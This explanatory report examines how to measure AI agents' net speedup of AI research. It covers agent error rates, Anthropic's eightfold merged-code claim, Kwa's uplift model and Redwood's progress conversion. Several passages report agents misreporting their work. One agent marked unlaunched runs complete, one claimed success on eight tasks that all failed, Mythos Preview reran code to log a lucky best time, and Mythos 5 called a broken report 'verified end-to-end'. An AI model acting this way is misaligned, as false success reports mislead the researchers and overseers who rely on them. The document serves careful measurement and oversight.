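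The agents also rejected some ideas too early. When they tried a new optimizer (the rule that updates a model during training), they did not always adjust basic settings such as the learning rate to suit it. They dropped one optimizer, SOAP, in the first round, but it later became part of the record-setting recipe. In the team's records, the early test would have counted as a valid negative result, although it was closer to an invalid result that the agents mistook for a valid one.

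Better models are less likely to reject a good idea because of a faulty or inconclusive test. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after one test and took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retested ideas that had failed earlier once the recipe had changed. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by retesting a setting that had not helped before.

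To prevent records set by luck, Prime Intellect required eight runs with fixed random starting points and set a margin that a useless change would pass only about once in a thousand attempts. At that rate, 700 useless changes would produce about 0.7 false successes instead of 35. A speedup calculation should include the seven additional runs used to check each candidate.

Gains on small models may still disappear on large ones. METR (2026) warned in April that tricks suited only to small models probably won't transfer, though developers have used one speedrun invention, the Muon optimizer, to train large models such as Kimi K2. Prime Intellect itself is not convinced that methods from the contest would be useful in real model training. A laboratory should therefore count a change as adopted only once it has worked at the scale the laboratory intends to use.

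### How often AI research agents get experiments wrong

Published error rates vary widely between agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared papers by three coding agents with the code and results behind them, and found mismatches in 77% of cases for Kimi Code, 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex. If every mismatch meant an invalid experiment, the 40 monthly experiments in the worked example would yield about 9 valid ones with Kimi Code and 38 with Codex. The speedup measured in valid runs would be 1.0 with Kimi Code and 4.2 with Codex.

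The largest recent test, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers computational science rather than AI research. Nine agents wrote follow-up papers on 15 open problems, using research directions that scientists had proposed. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's, but none from the other six agents did.

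A paper failed if it broke any one of the integrity rules, so the 84% failure rate does not mean that 84% of the experiments were worthless. 90 papers failed at least partly because the text did not match the code. When Lee and colleagues required papers to meet only 90% of the rules, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's papers passed, as did 9 each from Sol and Opus 5.5. Astra graded the papers, including its own.

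In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined the same papers more closely. In a sample of 30, a second AI judge from a different company passed twice as many papers as the first, though it ranked the companies' agents in the same order. The researchers also checked 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, run or measure.

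This distinction matters for net speedup because the two errors take different amounts of work to fix. If an agent ran the right experiment but copied a number from the wrong file, a colleague can correct the paper without using more compute. If the agent never ran the experiment, the team has to run it. Both errors are difficult to find. A simple check that a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

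Older studies of AI agents doing research also found high error rates. In MLR-Bench (2025), cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. EXP-Bench (2025) traced 39.7% of agents' failures to missing essential components and 19.7% to incorrect interpretation. An experiment with a missing component usually has to be run again, while a misread result may need only a new analysis. Both benchmarks tested models that are now well out of date.

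Agents can also draw overly broad conclusions from experiments they report honestly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and six days to answer them. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, even though the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal was useful. Each test may have produced a valid negative result, but the general conclusion was unfounded.

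Agents are often poor at catching their own errors. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 attempts and found overly lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 built its completeness check from the list of runs it had launched instead of its original plan. The check marked all 41 runs complete, although the agent had never launched four of the planned experiments. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims even in papers that had passed automated review.

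Independent checks are more reliable than an agent's own claims of success. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that one agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification, and that this gap closed only after its developers made the system verify each result. In the calculation, such checks move invalid results from undetected to detected, but they add checking time.

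Few of these studies measured how often people make the same mistakes without AI, so most of them can't supply a baseline error rate. Human researchers certainly make mistakes too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention an automated check of psychology papers that found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of them, so a team should not assume that its earlier work had an error rate of zero.

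### When debt in research code comes due

Most experimental code is used only briefly. In the worked example, 37 of the 40 monthly experiments lead to no lasting change, so nobody has to maintain their code. Assuming four hours per experiment, tidying all 40 would take 160 hours, while tidying only the three adopted changes would take 12. Kirgis and colleagues found that one agent left its results in a sprawling set of folders, but noted that this is also common in academic research. The disorder matters little if no one opens the folders again.

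A team can skip tidying a throwaway script, but it should still check that the script tests the intended idea, because an error there could lead to a flawed research claim. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, observe that such a claim can mislead an entire field, a greater harm than the afternoon lost to a buggy prototype.

Technical debt in shared training code does much more harm, because many experiments depend on that code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the program silently ignored one of its settings for months. METR reported in April that people had missed the bug until an AI agent found it. Any experiment that changed only this setting would have compared the program with itself, and its author could easily have concluded that the setting didn't matter.

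Evaluation code carries a similar risk. Suppose a team discovers that its scoring program has been wrong for six months. With AI, it would have to recheck 180 experiments it had counted as valid, compared with 54 without AI. At $500 a run, repeating them all would cost $90,000 instead of $27,000. The team would also have to correct its earlier speedup figures, since they included invalid results.

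Prototypes can also become permanent when a team builds on a successful experiment without rewriting it. Sculley and colleagues counted old experimental branches as technical debt in machine learning systems, and research agents can add such branches quickly. Prime Intellect found that its agents kept adding components to their training recipes but rarely tried removing any. When staff had them remove components, one recipe reached its target about 20 steps sooner, because some components had been making it worse. These clean-up rounds took about 5% of all runs and belong in the maintenance entry for the adopted changes.

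## Checking a published claim: Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code

In 2026 Anthropic published three figures for its own acceleration: about 8 times from a count of merged code, about 4 times from a survey of its staff, and less than 2 times from a judgement about its overall pace of progress. Each measures something different, and none subtracts the work of review, repair and upkeep.

### The figures and their baselines

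In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level by the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

The baseline for the eightfold rise is not entirely clear. The article's introduction compares 2026 with 2021–2025, but output had already begun to rise in 2025. Including that year raises the average, so eight times the average would be more than eight times the 2024 level. The figure is also a mean, so, as Kwa points out, it does not describe the median contributor. Anthropic divides all merged code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, so a few people running many agents can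 raise the mean.

If an engineer now merges 8 units of code for every 1 in 2024, and Claude wrote 80% of them, up to 1.6 units came from elsewhere. That is more than the engineer's entire output in 2024, yet few people at Anthropic still write much code by hand. Anthropic says its attribution system has gaps and that the remaining code includes automatically generated files. If the volume of these files grew faster than that of other code, they also inflate the eightfold figure.

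Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It also cites a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most tasks that nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic expects the true figure was "somewhat lower", because respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and because developers tend to overestimate their gains.

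The article contains some evidence on quality, but little that can be used in a net calculation. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they did not all agree. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of Claude's sessions succeeded in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude counted a session as successful if the agent finished without needing correction, so a fault found a week later would not change the result. Anthropic also says human review has become a bottleneck, but it does not report how many hours review takes.

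### From merged code to researcher uplift

In July, Kwa estimated what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift. An uplift of 3 here means AI is as useful as having every researcher work three times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The assumptions and conclusion are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them.

The calculation starts from the fact that coding is only part of a researcher's job:

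Research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, the uplift is M^β. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding, so an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83.

The estimated uplift depends heavily on the assumption that researchers spent half their time coding. Kwa chose that figure as roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift falls to 2.3 if researchers spent 40% of their time coding, and to exactly 2 if they spent a third.

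The formula also assumes that code can replace other work to a particular degree. But extra code may be nearly useless without more thinking, or it may replace some of that thinking. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with different elasticities of substitution, where a low value means code is a poor replacement for other work.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
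|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor replacement for other work, sensible researchers spend less time on it, so producing eight times as much requires an enormous coding speedup, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speedup explains the same output. Kwa considers the first row implausible because it would mean that Anthropic's researchers hardly code at all.

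This stability is partly a coincidence, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8. If the true increase were fourfold, the uplift would range from 1.9 to 2.1 for elasticities between 2 and 0.5.

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as simple scripts, more than high-stakes code. A further version of Kwa's model separates the two and assumes that the high-stakes speedup is the cube root of the low-stakes speedup. If researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between the two, low-stakes coding must now be 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster, which gives an uplift of 2.49. The uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the divisions of time that Kwa finds plausible, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

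### What would bring the uplift below 2

All these results assume that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024. The most obvious way this could be wrong is if code has become more verbose, with more lines for the same functionality. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI produced code 1.22 to 2.57 times as long with it. Kwa uses 1.83 as a rough central estimate. The table below applies the same formulas to other values, including code that is twice as long.

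| Length of new code for the same functionality | Increase after adjustment | Uplift, all code alike | Uplift, low- and high-stakes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 8 | 2.83 | 2.33–2.66 |
| 1.22 times | 6.6 | 2.56 | 2.16–2.46 |
| 1.83 times | 4.4 | 2.09 | 1.84–2.08 |
| 2 times | 4 | 2.00 | 1.77–2.00 |
| 2.57 times | 3.1 | 1.76 | 1.60–1.79 |

Doubling the length therefore brings the uplift down to 2 or slightly less. This estimate is a little low, because it treats all new code as verbose. If only the 80% that Claude wrote were twice as long as necessary, the adjusted increase would be 4.8 and the simpler model would give an uplift of 2.2.

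Kwa doubts that verbosity accounts for much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones in use then, so most of the later rise from 2.5 to 8 must have another cause. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on an impression of how wordy the newer models are. Kwa also concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated.

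New code may also do something new but of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Such code still has some value if people choose their tasks sensibly. Someone who spends an hour on a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand presumably values the tool at least as much as an hour of ordinary work, so each of those 25 hours is worth at least 4% of an ordinary hour.

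The effect depends on how much of this code there is. If it is worth a tenth as much as other code and makes up 27% of merged lines, the share Anthropic staff reported for all their Claude-assisted work in 2025, the uplift falls only from 2.83 to 2.46. If it makes up half, the uplift falls to 2.1. Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years.

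Finally, some code may contribute nothing to research. Kwa's model infers the value of code from the time people choose to spend on it, so the model fails if people write more code because coding has become more fun. Anthropic also writes code for its products. Suppose it used to merge equal amounts of research code and product code, and that research code has since risen fourfold and product code twelvefold. Total merged code would still have risen eightfold, but the research uplift would be √4, or 2.

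Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might have very little value. Together, these two problems would reduce the eightfold rise to roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and the uplift to only 1.6.

None of these adjustments subtracts the later work of reviewing and repairing code. The model holds other work constant, but researchers have less time for it when there is eight times as much code to review and repair. If review and repair took 30% of the hours researchers used to spend on other work, the uplift would fall from 2.83 to √(8 × 0.7), or 2.4. If the code were also twice as long, the uplift would be 1.7. A separate discount for short-lived code is less justified, since most survival studies found no large difference between agent code and human-written code.

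The estimate could also be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2. A range of about 1.6 to 3.2 is therefore easier to defend than the claim that the uplift is above 2, although Kwa's 2.5 is a sensible central value.

### Data that would narrow the range

Anthropic could settle most of these questions with records it already has or could collect from a sample.

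| Question | Internal data | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new code more verbose? | Random samples of code from 2024 and 2026, shortened as far as possible without changing what they do | If the 2026 code shrinks by half and the 2024 code hardly at all, divide the eightfold rise by two |
| Is much of it of little value? | A sample of merged changes whose authors say whether they would have done the work by hand, with usage logs from three months later | Discount changes that nobody would have made and nobody uses |
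| Does it contribute to research? | Merged lines by purpose: research, products and internal tools | Use only the increase in research code |
| How important is coding? | Researchers' time by activity, before and after they adopted agents | Replace the assumed half, and estimate the elasticity from the change |
| How much later work does it cause? | Hours of review and repair per finished task | Subtract them from the time left for other work |

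The time records are probably the best place to start, because they test two assumptions. If researchers spend about the same share of their time coding as before, the elasticity is close to 1. If that share has fallen sharply, coding must have become extremely fast, and something else now limits research.

### Researcher uplift and the pace of AI progress

Even a perfect estimate of researcher uplift would not show how much faster AI is improving, because progress also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out a simple way to convert one into the other. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, assumes that the pace of research on algorithms depends on labour and on compute for experiments:

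Pace of research = uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45

The compute term stays at 1, because extra chips are not a benefit of AI assistance. Redwood also assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress, while the other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect:

Pace of AI progress = ⅔ × pace of research + ⅓

| Researcher uplift | Source of the uplift figure | Pace of research | Pace of AI progress |
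|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood's own guess | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.0 | Eightfold code, twice as verbose | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4.0 | Anthropic's survey | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | Needed for a doubling of progress | 2.50 | 2.00 |

Anthropic could therefore report eight times as much code and a fourfold gain in output, and still say without contradiction that its progress had not doubled. The exponents are uncertain, however. Redwood considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

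Anthropic made a similar argument in April, in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview. It said that promising ideas have to be tested at scale, which takes compute, and put the resulting multiplier for overall progress below 2. It also estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff reported, or about 40. If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, this implies an exponent of only 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of just 1.3. Redwood was very sceptical of this estimate and asked Anthropic to publish the model behind it.

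The system card also reports that, in the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. On follow-up, each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Anthropic's June article describes Claude agents working on a safety problem in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision loses, compared with 23% for two human researchers over about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it would not yet count as an adopted improvement.

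The capability trend is harder to reconcile with slow acceleration. In April, Anthropic's combined index of many benchmarks was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the bend in the trend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the faster rise to human research. It called this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. The claim that AI had not doubled the pace therefore depended on a judgement about causes that outsiders could not check.

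By June a newer model, Mythos 5, had scored about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had. Anthropic interpreted this as a single jump, not a compounding acceleration. The Mythos 5 system card described AI's contribution as "well short of" a sustained doubling and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement.

In August, Anthropic again estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold, SiliconANGLE reported. However, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was less confident in its assessment of its strongest internal model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

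### The dispute over the fourfold survey result

Redwood Research objected to the fourfold figure soon after it appeared in the April system card. Anthropic had written that the answers varied widely, that their geometric mean was on the order of 4, and that this was consistent with its own experience. It did not say in the card what it had asked.

Redwood pointed out that "four times as productive" has several meanings. It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is a much smaller gain because four times as many people can't finish a long chain of dependent steps four times as quickly. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is the uplift on new tasks.

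If the strongest meaning were correct, Redwood would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4. It thought this very unlikely. It guessed, with low confidence, that AI was as useful as speeding up all employees by a factor of 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It believed well-informed Anthropic staff would give answers closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Anthropic answers part of the objection in its June article. It gives the sample size, explains that the question was about projects people would have pursued regardless, refers readers to a later system card for the method, and concedes that the true uplift was lower. Anthropic still found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

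Kwa's analysis is a more substantial reply because it estimates an uplift above 2 from merged code, without relying on self-reported productivity. But the gap between 1.55 and 2.5 is smaller than it seems, because Kwa's simplest model gives 1.7 when the code is twice as long and review takes the extra time assumed above.

Another possible way to connect the figures is to separate speed from value, as METR (2026) did in its survey of technical workers because earlier surveys had blurred the two. The respondents' median estimate of speed was 1.5 to 2 times as high as their estimates of value. If Anthropic's staff answered in terms of speed and had the same gap, their fourfold estimate would correspond to a 2- to 2.7-fold gain in value. This discount may be too large, since Anthropic's question already excluded many low-value tasks.

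An organisation can also speed up less than its individual staff do. If most staff work four times as fast but all wait for the same computing cluster, the company's research speeds up by much less than four times. The company can buy compute or move people to the slowest stage, so the gap should shrink over time, though new models may create bottlenecks faster than the company can remove them.

A better survey would help with some of this. Redwood recommended asking people who understand the definitions and have thought about the question, even if they are not a representative sample, and having a third party run the survey at several companies. METR had criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and a single answer can noticeably change the result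 of a small survey.

### What a company should disclose

A reader can turn a published speedup into a net figure only if the company provides the missing data. The table compares the data in Anthropic's June article with what a reader would need.

| Item | In Anthropic's article | What would make the figure checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Merged lines per contributor | Finished tasks or adopted research results of similar value |
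| Window | One quarter, with an inconsistent baseline and no follow-up | A fixed baseline, and equal follow-up after the merge for old and new work |
| Review and repair | A statement that review is a bottleneck | Hours per finished task, before and after |
| Defects and reverts | Session success, as judged by Claude | Share of merged changes that people later reverted or repaired |
| Discarded runs | No count | Experiments started, valid and adopted, with computing costs |
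| Uncertainty | Single figures, with a warning that they are too high | A range, with the assumptions behind each end |

The example team, whose authoring time fell from 10 hours to 2.5, could write a good disclosure in a few lines. It would state that total hours per feature fell from 20 to 14.5, a net speedup of 1.38, with a range of 0.98 to 1.74 because expected maintenance with AI could be twice or half the estimate. It would also report how long it had followed the code and how many features it had abandoned. A reader who disagreed with the maintenance estimate could then replace it.

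Discarded runs need their own line because agents can produce them in large numbers. In one case from the April system card, Mythos Preview had finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best time, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. A count of experiments would include all of these runs, and a list of improvements might include a false gain of 1.4%.

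Anthropic's benchmark results show why a range is safer than one number. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made a small training program about 52 times faster. It later found that the result depended on which processor each run happened to get. On fixed hardware the same model scored 61, and the June card listed the model's earlier published value as 42. Anthropic warns that none of these figures represents a real-world training speedup.

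Two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would fill important gaps in the list. One is how researchers divide their time, which would show whether AI has freed them for other work or just moved them from writing to checking. A company could collect this data with short diaries from a random sample of staff, although diaries have the same gaps as other time logs.

The other is the defect rate in AI-generated research output. Measuring it takes more work, because someone has to examine outputs that nobody had reason to doubt, but sampling keeps the workload manageable. If a company checks 200 outputs for two hours each and finds 20 defective, it has spent 400 hours and can put the defect rate between about 6% and 15%. It would also need a matching sample of work done without AI.

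Anthropic has published something close to a defect count for Mythos 5. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, it found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one of those 16, the model described a revenue report as "verified end-to-end", but the report failed as soon as the user ran it. Claude searched the transcripts for these problems, so the counts could miss errors it did not recognise. Anthropic also did not report how long people took to repair the errors.

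Anthropic says that competition makes it difficult to be fully transparent about its internal measures of acceleration. A detailed breakdown of researchers' time or failed experiments could reveal what a company is working on. But most of the listed measures are ratios, such as review hours per task now compared with 2024, which reveal little about any particular project. For the rest, an outside assessor could examine the original records and publish the net speedup with its range. Readers would still have to trust the assessor, but they would know what the company had counted.
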